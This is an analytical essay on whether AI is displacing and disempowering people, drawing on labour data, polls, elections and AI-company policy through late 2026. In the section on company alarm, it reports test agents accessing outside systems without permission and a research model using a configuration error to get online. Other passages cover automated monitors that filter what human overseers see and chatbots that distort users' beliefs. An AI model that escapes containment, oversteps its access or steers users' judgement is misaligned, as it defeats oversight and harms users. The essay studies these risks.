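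Time to react to a disruptive technology helps only people who have the means to act. Governments used the 13 years between the first warning about CFCs and the treaty limiting them to gather evidence and negotiate. Handloom weavers had about as long between the first fall in their pay and the rapid spread of power looms in the 1820s, but they had no vote, no legal unions and few other jobs open to them.

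People were still needed in every one of these successes. Seed companies needed shoppers, utilities needed customers and investors, and Victorian factory owners needed workers. The ozone treaty is the most encouraging case for anyone worried about obsolescence, because scientists persuaded governments, with voters' support, without anyone going on strike. But those governments still depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. None of these cases can show whether people could correct a government or an industry that no longer depended on them, which is the situation Kulveit and his co-authors describe.

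### Who gets to write the history

Whether balance returned depends on which country you study. Indian spinners were once reputed to be the most productive in the world. Then cheap cloth from Lancashire took much of the market from India's spinners and weavers, while British rule kept India from protecting them with tariffs. Average incomes in India grew very little until after independence in 1947. A historian who studies only Britain finds that balance returned within a few decades, because much of the adjustment happened in other countries.

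Fatal failures create a more serious problem, since they leave nobody to record them. Suppose 100 civilisations each face five dangerous technologies, with an 80% chance of surviving each one. About 33 survive all five. If the chance is 99% instead, about 95 survive. In both cases, every surviving historian would find five dangers and five escapes, and couldn't tell from that record whether the chance had been 80% or 99%. This is a much smaller problem for losses that people live through. Wage tables and parliamentary reports recorded the weavers' ruin, so people studying how badly workers can fare in a market aren't limited to the lucky cases.

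Near misses are better evidence about fatal risks than survival alone, because anyone able to look back has survived, however large the risk was, but survivors can still count the near misses. Brown and Duguid credit Robert Oppenheimer's warnings about the atomic age with helping to prevent the disaster he foresaw. The treaties and institutions that followed may well have helped too. But in September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. He was right, but he later said he had been only about half sure.

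## How far has AI displaced people by late 2026?

No earlier technology could do as many different jobs as AI, so the history of looms and reactors is only a rough guide to how people will fare. But some narrower predictions can be tested directly against data from the first few years of widespread AI use.

| Measure | If AI is displacing people | If people and firms are adjusting |
|---|---|---|
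| Jobs | Exposed occupations shrink, and nothing elsewhere makes up for it | Other occupations or new firms take people on |
| Labour share | Falls as AI spreads | Holds steady or recovers |
| Output | Grows with less human work | Grows only as fast as people can check and finish it |
| Decisions | People stop reviewing what AI decides | People move from doing the work to supervising it |
| Judgement and culture | People follow AI against their own values, and human makers lose their audience | People use AI as a tool and go on choosing for themselves |

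This evidence can't settle the long-run argument. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world where AI outcompetes people in nearly every role, which hasn't happened, and wages in Korinek and Suh's model can rise for years before they collapse. But the evidence can test claims about the present, such as that displacement is already widespread or that AI has changed nothing.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

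The most closely watched evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, then compare each group's employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

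Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

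The 19% compares young people's employment in exposed occupations with their employment in unexposed ones, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of young people in exposed jobs have lost them. Suppose each group employs 100 young people, and ten who would have taken exposed jobs take unexposed ones instead. The groups then employ 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, and nobody is out of work. Something like this accounts for much of the 19%. For every 100 young workers in the sample in 2022, exposed occupations lost about six and the others gained about four. Young people's total employment fell by only 1.9%, though every older group's grew.

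Recent graduates who found work may have ended up in worse jobs. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for the second quarter of 2026, when 5.6% of recent American graduates were unemployed and 42% were underemployed, meaning they had jobs that don't usually require a degree. But underemployment has been around 40% or higher for most of the past three decades, so AI can't be the main reason for it.

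Firms have mostly reduced young people's employment by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing them. Departures fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. This makes the losses easy to overlook and hard to resist, because people who were never hired have no employer to strike against.

Pay has hardly changed either. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, wage cuts discourage further automation. Those cuts don't seem to have started for young workers, though the data leave out bonuses and shares, and employers are often slow to cut salaries.

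### AI or remote work?

Several things happened to young workers at about the same time, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the effect of AI. Occupations exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen about 30 points by the same measure, erasing that gain and leaving it about 17 points below where it was before the pandemic.

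The Harvard economist David Deming thinks remote work is a more likely cause of the decline in junior hiring than AI. He told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that the decline began about six months before ChatGPT's release. Remote work may plausibly have reduced junior hiring by making junior staff more expensive to train, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). Lambert and Schindler analyzed online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring was much weaker once they accounted for remote work.

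In the payroll data, remote work explains much less. Young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations did about 18 percentage points worse than those in the least exposed fifth, and about 15 points worse after adjusting for remote work. The gap also appears among bank tellers, receptionists and others who can't easily work from home. The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI.

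Controlling for education makes a bigger difference, cutting the 18 points to 9. Controlling for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, which could be due to chance. Perhaps the pandemic damaged the schooling of people who went into graduate jobs. But AI is particularly good at the written, teachable knowledge that degrees provide, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's own effect.

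The pattern across jobs is better evidence that AI is responsible. Records of how people use the chatbot Claude indicate which occupations mainly hand tasks over to it and which mainly use it for help. Young people's employment fell in occupations that mainly hand tasks over, and was flat or rising in those that mainly use it for help. Neither interest rates nor remote work would be expected to produce this difference.

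The effect may be much smaller nationwide. A large government survey for 2022 to 2024 puts the gap between the most and least exposed young workers at about 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The ADP sample gives 13 points for a comparable period, but it contains few small firms. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, points out in *Class of 2026* that unemployment rose over three years among young people both with and without degrees, and it doubts that AI is responsible. That rise is compatible with the payroll data, because someone who wanted an exposed job but took another isn't unemployed.

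AI has probably displaced some newcomers from particular occupations at large employers, while the workforce as a whole has adjusted. How much of the 19% is due to AI remains unknown.

### New jobs take longer to count

Statistics can exaggerate displacement because lost jobs show up in payrolls at once, while new jobs may not appear until somebody founds a company and starts hiring. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, look for this delay in the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost almost a million.

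Part of that contrast comes from how jobs are counted, because a firm in its first year can only add jobs, and any it cuts a year later count as losses at existing firms. But new firms kept about 80% of their initial employment after five years, and by 1998 firms founded since 1978 employed 42% of the workforce. In the industries most exposed to automation, older firms shrank early and newer ones seem to have grown later, although the estimates of that growth are very uncertain.

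Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the AI company micro1, then apply the same approach to AI. Up to early 2026, industries more exposed to language models neither lost nor created noticeably more jobs than others, which is what their model predicts if AI spreads slowly. In the model, a sudden improvement in AI would cut paid hours by 4.6%, but the same improvement spread over seven years would cut them by only a quarter of a percent before they recovered. They admit that the data would look the same if AI had no effect.

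Studies find 10% to 20% more business formation in industries where AI can help with founding a company, an early sign of new activity. This may not lead to jobs, since a founder who has AI to write the code and answer customers may never hire anyone. So far, job flows across industries show neither displacement nor adjustment.

### Adoption and the labour share

Most American firms still don't use AI. In September 2023, 3.7% told the Census Bureau that they did, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. The bureau later changed its question, and under the new wording the share rose from about 18% to about 22% in eight months of 2025 and 2026. At that rate, half of all firms wouldn't be using AI until about 2031. But the survey counts a corner shop and a supermarket chain as one firm each, so the share of workers whose employers use AI is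 probably higher.

AI adoption is too limited to explain much of the fall in the labour share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share at 53.8% for American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. It was above 60% around 2000, and most of the fall happened before ChatGPT existed. (The 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite covers the whole economy.)

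Relative disempowerment would show up as a fall in labour's share of income, but so far such a fall is poor evidence that AI is the cause. The evidence would be stronger if the share fell fastest in the industries that use AI most.

### Much more code, slightly more software

Programmers adopted AI earlier and more heavily than almost anyone else. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang study more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They match each developer who adopts an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier and compare their later output.

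Developers using all the AI tools together, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, write about 17 times as many lines of code. They record 180% more commits (bundles of related changes), but work on only 50% more projects and publish only 30% more releases. People still have to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare a version for users, and AI has sped up these steps much less.

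Demirer and colleagues estimate how badly extra code substitutes for human effort at the next step. Their figure, an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, is low enough to create a bottleneck. With equal weights for illustration, it gives

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $Y$ is finished output, $C$ is code and $H$ is human effort at the next step, all starting at 1. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

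This is good evidence that software companies still need people, but the people who review code are not always the ones who used to write it. A firm that needs more experienced reviewers does not therefore need more beginners. The bottleneck can also change. Newer agents already do some of the later work, whereas autocomplete alone had raised releases by only 10%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic too, which gives the company a strong reason to automate it.

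Cheaper software could still create work for developers if people wanted much more software. On three of the four app marketplaces in the study, the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen on any of them, and more new apps find almost no users. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit. So far, the figures show that developers have adjusted by producing more and are still needed, but not that demand has grown in a way that would employ more of them.

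### Research that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, introduced an index meant to measure how much of its own research the company delegates to AI, based on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured.

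According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026. Claude examined how people and AI did them, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation. Anthropic and its own model made this assessment, and an outside rater might have drawn the line between AI helping with a task and leading it somewhere else.

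The index can also jump when the underlying change is modest. More than 90% of the work had already reached at least the level just below "leads", where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. If many of those tasks were near the boundary, a slightly better model would move them across it within months. The percentage of work also doesn't measure who makes the important choices, and a single decision about what to train can matter more than a thousand routine fixes.

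Even so, a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is probably not just a quirk of measurement. The effect on output seems smaller. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

Anthropic's figures on supervision may be more important for human control. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. Automated monitors checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another automated system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for review, and about 50 of these reached a person. Researchers presumably also look at their own agents' results. But at this scale people can only supervise through other machines, so their control depends on which cases those machines send them.

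The index therefore shows that researchers really are delegating work and have adjusted by supervising more and doing less themselves. It doesn't show whether Anthropic needs fewer researchers.

### Judgement in private life

Kulveit and his co-authors worry about personal judgement as well as jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) was the first large attempt to measure how often a chatbot weakens people's judgement. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic when the paper came out in January 2026, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, are among Kulveit's co-authors.

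The researchers call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't truly their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, since someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with GPS. Because a transcript rarely reveals a person's deepest values, the researchers mostly measure the potential for harm, such as when a chatbot confirms a user's delusion or writes all of their romantic messages.

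The study used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds of harm was rarer, but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

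The researchers also found signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some of them ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that didn't fit their values, for example by sending messages Claude had drafted. Some of them regretted it immediately.

Because these events are so rare, small classification errors matter. If Claude wrongly labelled one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, that would produce a rate of 0.05% on its own. The check against human raters was also lenient. Over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a moderate case labelled severe would pass. Claude could also miss real cases, because people who later regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

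Even the higher rates describe a small minority of uses, so the study doesn't show that people in general have stopped thinking for themselves. Two other findings are more worrying. Among conversations that users submitted as feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who send feedback may have changed. Users also gave these potentially harmful conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. If companies train their systems to win immediate approval, they may amplify the problem without customers complaining.

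Sharma and colleagues suggest how individuals' deference to AI could lead to a loss of collective influence. People who rely on AI may outcompete people who don't, and if their work reflects the AI's values more than their own, more and more of the economy and culture will too. This is still a hypothesis, and the study doesn't measure people's influence over the economy or culture.

### Who writes what people read?

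Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of all new text that AI writes, because detectors make mistakes and many documents are part human and part machine. Estimates for particular kinds of text are more useful. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues searched biomedical abstracts for words that chatbots overuse, such as "delves", and concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of those published in 2024. That figure includes abstracts that people wrote and a chatbot only edited.

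Reimers and Waldfogel, cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality declined. If people wrote as many books as before and AI accounts for the rest, two thirds of new releases involve AI. But AI's share of reading could be far lower, since most new books have few readers, whoever writes them.

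In culture, displacement depends more on the share of attention than on the share of production. A million unread novels don't displace a novelist unless they make her own book impossible to find. Goldberg and Lam found some evidence of such crowding in a marketplace for stock images, where an influx of new pictures pushed out established suppliers. Photographers there were especially vulnerable because buyers of stock images usually don't care who made a picture. For books, the evidence so far shows a large increase in supply but doesn't show that human authors have lost their readers.

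### What nobody measures yet

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that tracks jobs by age and AI exposure every month. But payroll data leave out people who have never been on a payroll. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to find out whether the missing junior employees are building careers elsewhere or losing years, as the handloom weavers did.

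Researchers also need better statistics on new work. Esposito and Zhang propose a "net reinstatement ratio" to compare the work AI creates with the work it displaces, because statistics that record new work late can overstate displacement for years. For culture, researchers lack a measure of how much of people's reading, listening and viewing time goes to things AI made.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns decisions. Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but no statistical office publishes this figure, and few companies outside the AI industry disclose anything like Anthropic's index. Evidence about government is mostly anecdotal, such as Sharma and colleagues' remark that British members of parliament appear to use AI to help write speeches. A useful survey would measure how often officials and managers overrule an AI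 system's recommendations, and how often they are right to do so. A very low rate of overruling could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is really checking, so the survey would also need to examine some of the accepted recommendations.

No one routinely measures whether organisations could take back the work they have given to AI. The share of tasks that AI does today is a poor guide to whether its users could manage without it next year. A city government could find out by switching off its AI systems for a day, much as hospitals test their emergency generators.

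## Does public fear change how AI is developed?

Joy's critics expected society to respond to warnings like his. In their first reply to him, Brown and Duguid gave two earlier examples, Malthus and the novelist H. G. Wells, who thought technology was outrunning society and would eventually crush it. They credit both men with helping to prevent the futures they predicted, because "once warned, society could galvanize itself into action." Wells is an odd choice, since two world wars followed his early warnings. Brown and Duguid complain that these prophets gave little thought to how people should respond, but say little themselves about how warnings lead to action.

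A warning about AI can prevent or reverse the harm it predicts only if three things happen. It has to reach people who can act on it, such as governors, voters or the heads of AI companies. What they do has to change how companies develop AI. And the change has to come before the harm, or at least while people can still undo the harm.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports on a June survey of 3,488 American adults, and Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) covers Quinnipiac University's March phone survey of 1,397 adults. Both pollsters had asked some of the same questions before.

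| Answer | Pollster | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | Pew | 37% (2021) | 52% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years | Pew | 64% (2024) | 71% |
| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | Quinnipiac | 44% (2025) | 55% |
| AI could make my own job obsolete, and this worries me (workers only) | Quinnipiac | 21% (2025) | 30% |
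| I use AI to research topics | Quinnipiac | 37% (2025) | 51% |

Most of the increase in concern among people aged 30 and over came between 2021 and 2023. Concern has kept rising among younger adults, and in June a majority of them were more concerned than excited for the first time.

People are using AI more even as they come to fear it more. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, while 50% called it good for them personally. These answers are consistent, since a student may get better marks with a chatbot and still think schools would be better off without chatbots. But if she keeps using it, the AI company loses no business because of her fear. Many Europeans who feared genetically modified food refused to buy it. Fear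 of AI has to influence companies mainly in other ways, such as through elections, employees and investors.

The October poll also suggests that many people fear something close to gradual disempowerment. In it, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The pollsters supplied the list of risks, though, so we can't tell how many people would have thought of losing the ability to make decisions without being prompted.

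Answers to poll questions about stopping AI depend heavily on wording. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, cites a September poll in which most people favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults it surveyed with YouGov that month wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted to slow it down, though they also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Someone could want to ban a future superintelligence and keep today's chatbots, but it would be hard for the United States to slow down and stay ahead of China unless China slowed down too.

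People who fear AI may also think they can't do anything about it. In an earlier survey of 2,064 adults, CBS News (2026) found that two thirds doubted government policy would ensure that people use AI appropriately. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who pictures self-driving lorries on his motorway day and night. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. The article also reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority.

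### Fear at the ballot box

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress and took at least five governorships from Republicans. Many had campaigned against data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a new data centre in their community, 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a similar share called them crucial, well below the shares who said the same of government corruption and the cost of living.

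Voters can call several issues crucial, and most probably didn't change sides over this one. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted Republican. However, if one in 20 of the voters who called the issue crucial switched parties, that would be about 1.15% of all voters. Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other, so the margin would move by about 2.3 points. That could decide a close race but wouldn't produce a landslide.

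An investment strategist quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump's midterm drubbing demonstrates power of data-center opponents* (2026) called the midterms "more like a referendum on AI than a referendum on Trump". Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology policy group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that such readings were "just wish-casting". The exit polls support Kovacevich on the national result.

The local referendums are clearer evidence, because people were voting only on data centres. According to the Associated Press, voters approved restrictions in 44 of the 45 contests with complete counts. But towns with already angry residents are more likely to hold such votes, so these places weren't typical. The measures also varied a lot. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* mentions outright bans, temporary pauses, limits on energy use and purely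 advisory votes.

The fear had reached politicians well before election day. In November 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, called his state the "epicenter of AI development". Less than a year later he halted approvals of new data centres, while his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, attacked him for welcoming them. Hindustan Times' *Politicians Who Once Championed Data Centers Are Now Bashing Them* describes similar reversals in both parties. In Wisconsin, a Republican pushed the Democratic candidate for governor, David Crowley, into supporting a moratorium. Donald Trump, who wasn't on the ballot, kept defending data centres. Politicians seem to have changed their minds because they expected voters to punish them, which can happen whether or not the issue decides an election.

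Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reports that wealthy AI investors and executives spent tens of millions of dollars supporting friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation. Kulveit and his co-authors worry that economic power will turn into political power. Voters largely resisted that in this election, but they still had jobs and lived in a country whose government needs them.

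### Objecting to a building

Opposition to data centres began to delay projects long before the midterms. According to Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security company, local opponents blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and $98 billion between March and June 2025 (Mother Jones, *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers*, 2025). Part of the increase may be because companies were proposing more data centres. By December 2025, towns or counties in at least fourteen states had imposed moratoriums (Ruddock, *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*, 2025). In September 2026, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of giant data centres, voted to pause new applications.

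Most opponents of AI data centres are worried about practical problems rather than human obsolescence. In the Quinnipiac poll, 65% opposed having one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a group that campaigns for secure AI, thinks data centres also represent people's fear of being replaced. CBS News found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good are more likely to oppose data centres, but it's unclear whether their fear of AI is a cause or a result of their objections to problems like noise.

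Politicians respond to the complaints people make. A company that pays for its own power plant, uses little water and muffles its fans has met the objections to its data center, but it can still automate as many jobs as before.

In Texas, the response has gone as far as pausing data centre approvals. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* explains that there were two pauses, which news reports often confused. On 3 August, Governor Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking a grid connection, and the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped giving those that need 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. On 21 September, he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres until the audit was complete. Campaigners then found that some permits were still going through, and the regulator shut down its automated filing system.

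The permit pause ended within two weeks of Abbott's defeat. His office told the regulator on 13 November that ERCOT had finished gathering information, and permits resumed by 16 November, although the full findings weren't due until 10 December. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX soon received a permit for a $24 billion project. There was no public sign at the end of November that the grid pause had ended. Hinojosa, who takes office in January, has promised a new moratorium until legislators agree on stricter rules.

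Reports that Texas froze 1,800 projects overstate the effect, because developers would never have built most of them. The number counts requests in ERCOT's queue, which totaled more than 474 gigawatts, while the highest demand ever recorded on the Texas grid is a little over 90.

### How much would this slow AI?

In *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval*, Doan, Ford and Eckhouse cite an estimate that Texas has nearly 30% of the American data-centre capacity due to open in 2028. An analyst they quote expects projects that already have power, permits and steel to continue, and those with power but no permits to be delayed by 12 to 18 months. Others may move to Louisiana or Oklahoma, or never happen.

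Suppose that half of the Texas capacity planned for 2028 slips by a year and nothing replaces it. The country would then open about 15% less capacity that year. Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year gives a rough idea of how long better chips and software would take to make up for this:

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/0.85)}{\ln 13} \approx 0.06 \text{ years}$$

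That is about three weeks. If opponents stopped half of all new American capacity, the same calculation gives a little over three months. The calculation probably understates the effect, because researchers need computing power to find the improvements, and making existing abilities cheaper to use isn't the same as advancing the frontier. Still, data-centre pauses would have to be much wider, or last much longer, to slow AI substantially.

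Investors could make them more effective. A company that borrows $10 billion at 8% owes $800 million in interest for each year of delay, so political risk alone can make a project unattractive, as it did with nuclear plants. The Associated Press reports that two days after the election the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy stock index, was 11% below its peak amid worries about borrowing costs and slower construction. Share prices move for many reasons, so a few bad days don't show that investors will stop funding data centres.

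A lasting shortage of computing power would help workers because, as Noah Smith argues, companies leave more work to people if AI hours stay expensive. People who vote against a data centre because of their electricity bill may therefore unintentionally protect somebody's job, unless the company builds it elsewhere.

### State laws

Some states regulate the AI systems themselves. In September 2025 California required the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. A year earlier its governor had vetoed a stricter bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. In December 2025 New York adopted a law similar to California's, and it takes effect in January 2027. These laws may make companies more careful, but don't require them to develop AI more slowly or keep anyone employed.

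A law that Illinois passed in August 2025 is narrower but more relevant to obsolescence. It bars AI systems from providing therapy, though licensed therapists may use them for tasks such as administration. Restrepo doubted that many patients would insist on a human therapist if an AI were just as good, but the Illinois law doesn't leave that choice to patients. Its stated purpose was to protect them from bad advice, so legislators may find it harder to defend if AI comes to give better advice than a person.

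Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to stop states from making their own AI rules, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that it considered too burdensome. An executive order alone can't repeal a state law. The midterm results make Congress less likely to help, but they don't guarantee new federal rules. The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026) reports that analysts expect gridlock while Trump can veto bills. Leading Democrats also have different priorities. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة التكنولوجيا بعد الانتخابات... نهاية «شهر العسل» أم إعادة تفاوض على النفوذ؟* says Senator Chuck Schumer wants to protect households from higher energy costs first, while Representative Lori Trahan wants independent tests of advanced models and clearer liability for the harm they cause.

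### Alarm inside the companies

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing accessed outside organisations' computer systems without permission. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the industry to slow down. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower gains in AI's capabilities. According to Townhall, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the call within days.

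Trump refused to slow AI development. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump saw leadership in AI as essential to competition with China, and that his allies called fears about AI overblown or self-serving. But at the end of September, he and six companies signed what Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

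Most of these promises had not yet reached their first deadline in early December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) says the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

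| Event | Stated trigger | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Local limits on data centres, 2025–26 | Power bills, water and noise | Delays in many places, and voters approved nearly every measure in November |
| Texas pauses, August and September 2026 | Strain on the grid and effects on communities | Permits resumed, while the grid pause apparently continued |
| Laws in California and New York, 2025 | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI | California's is in force, and New York's starts in January |
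| Illinois law, August 2025 | Unsafe therapy by chatbots | In force |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | AI progress outrunning safety, including AI that builds its successors | No binding effect |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Capabilities advancing too fast | Rival executives endorsed it, but there is no agreed slowdown |
| Anthropic's pauses, summer 2026 | Incidents during security tests | Some evaluations and riskier training stopped for several weeks |
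| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | A model gained limited internet access | Training resumed on 1 October |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Safety of advanced AI, after the executives' warnings | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December |

### Would the companies have paused anyway?

Biggs's test here is whether OpenAI would still have stopped training its best models in September if the public had been completely relaxed about AI. It probably would have, at least briefly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to get online, and that OpenAI used the pause to tighten its security and block internet access. A company has its own reasons to fix a system that its models can escape from, whether or not the public is worried.

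The timing also suggests that incidents, rather than public opinion, led to the pauses. Most of the increase in concern among people over 30 had happened by 2023, but the pauses came in the summer and autumn of 2026, soon after specific failures. The pauses ended when the companies thought they had dealt with those failures, although the public was still concerned.

Public fear may still have affected how the companies responded. A firm that expects hearings, lawsuits and hostile voters has more reason to disclose an incident and to be seen fixing it. We can't check this without knowing what executives said to one another, and they could sincerely give the security failure as their reason whether or not public fear influenced them.

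The letter and Amodei's essay are better examples of fear affecting AI companies, but the fear came mainly from insiders. The signatories worked on the technology and could see its problems directly, as Joy could in 2000. Unlike most of the public, they can slow a company down by refusing to work on something or by leaving. Their influence depends on companies needing them, so it could shrink as AI takes over more of the research. Kulveit and colleagues make this argument about workers in general.

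Voters had a clearer effect on where and how companies build. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it develops data centres and asked legislators for clear rules. Trump also softened his language. In September he had called the idea of AI taking over "a hoax" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). After the election he told CBS's *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails", but insisted that regulation mustn't leave the United States far behind China. According to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), it was unclear how strong those guardrails would be. By early December the main result was a set of dates for the voluntary accord he had signed before the vote.

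### More fear, more spending

In February 2026, when public concern was already high, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new policy didn't commit it to pausing unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company that stops alone may lose customers and researchers to rivals who continue, and Anthropic gave that risk more weight than the value of a firm promise. Its pauses that summer show that a company can stop some work without a pledge, but they were limited and temporary, and outsiders can't rely on another pause as they could if the company had pledged it.

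Spending has grown throughout. Birnbaum reports that in March, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. According to The National, data-centre capacity under construction in the United States rose by 48% between December and June, while local opposition also grew. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost $17 billion, 47% more than in the previous quarter.

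Spending might have grown even faster without public fear, but these figures show that any restraint has been much weaker than the forces pushing spending up. Nothing so far resembles Jedlička's "social singularity", which would have to redirect how people develop or govern AI.

### Who gains from the alarm?

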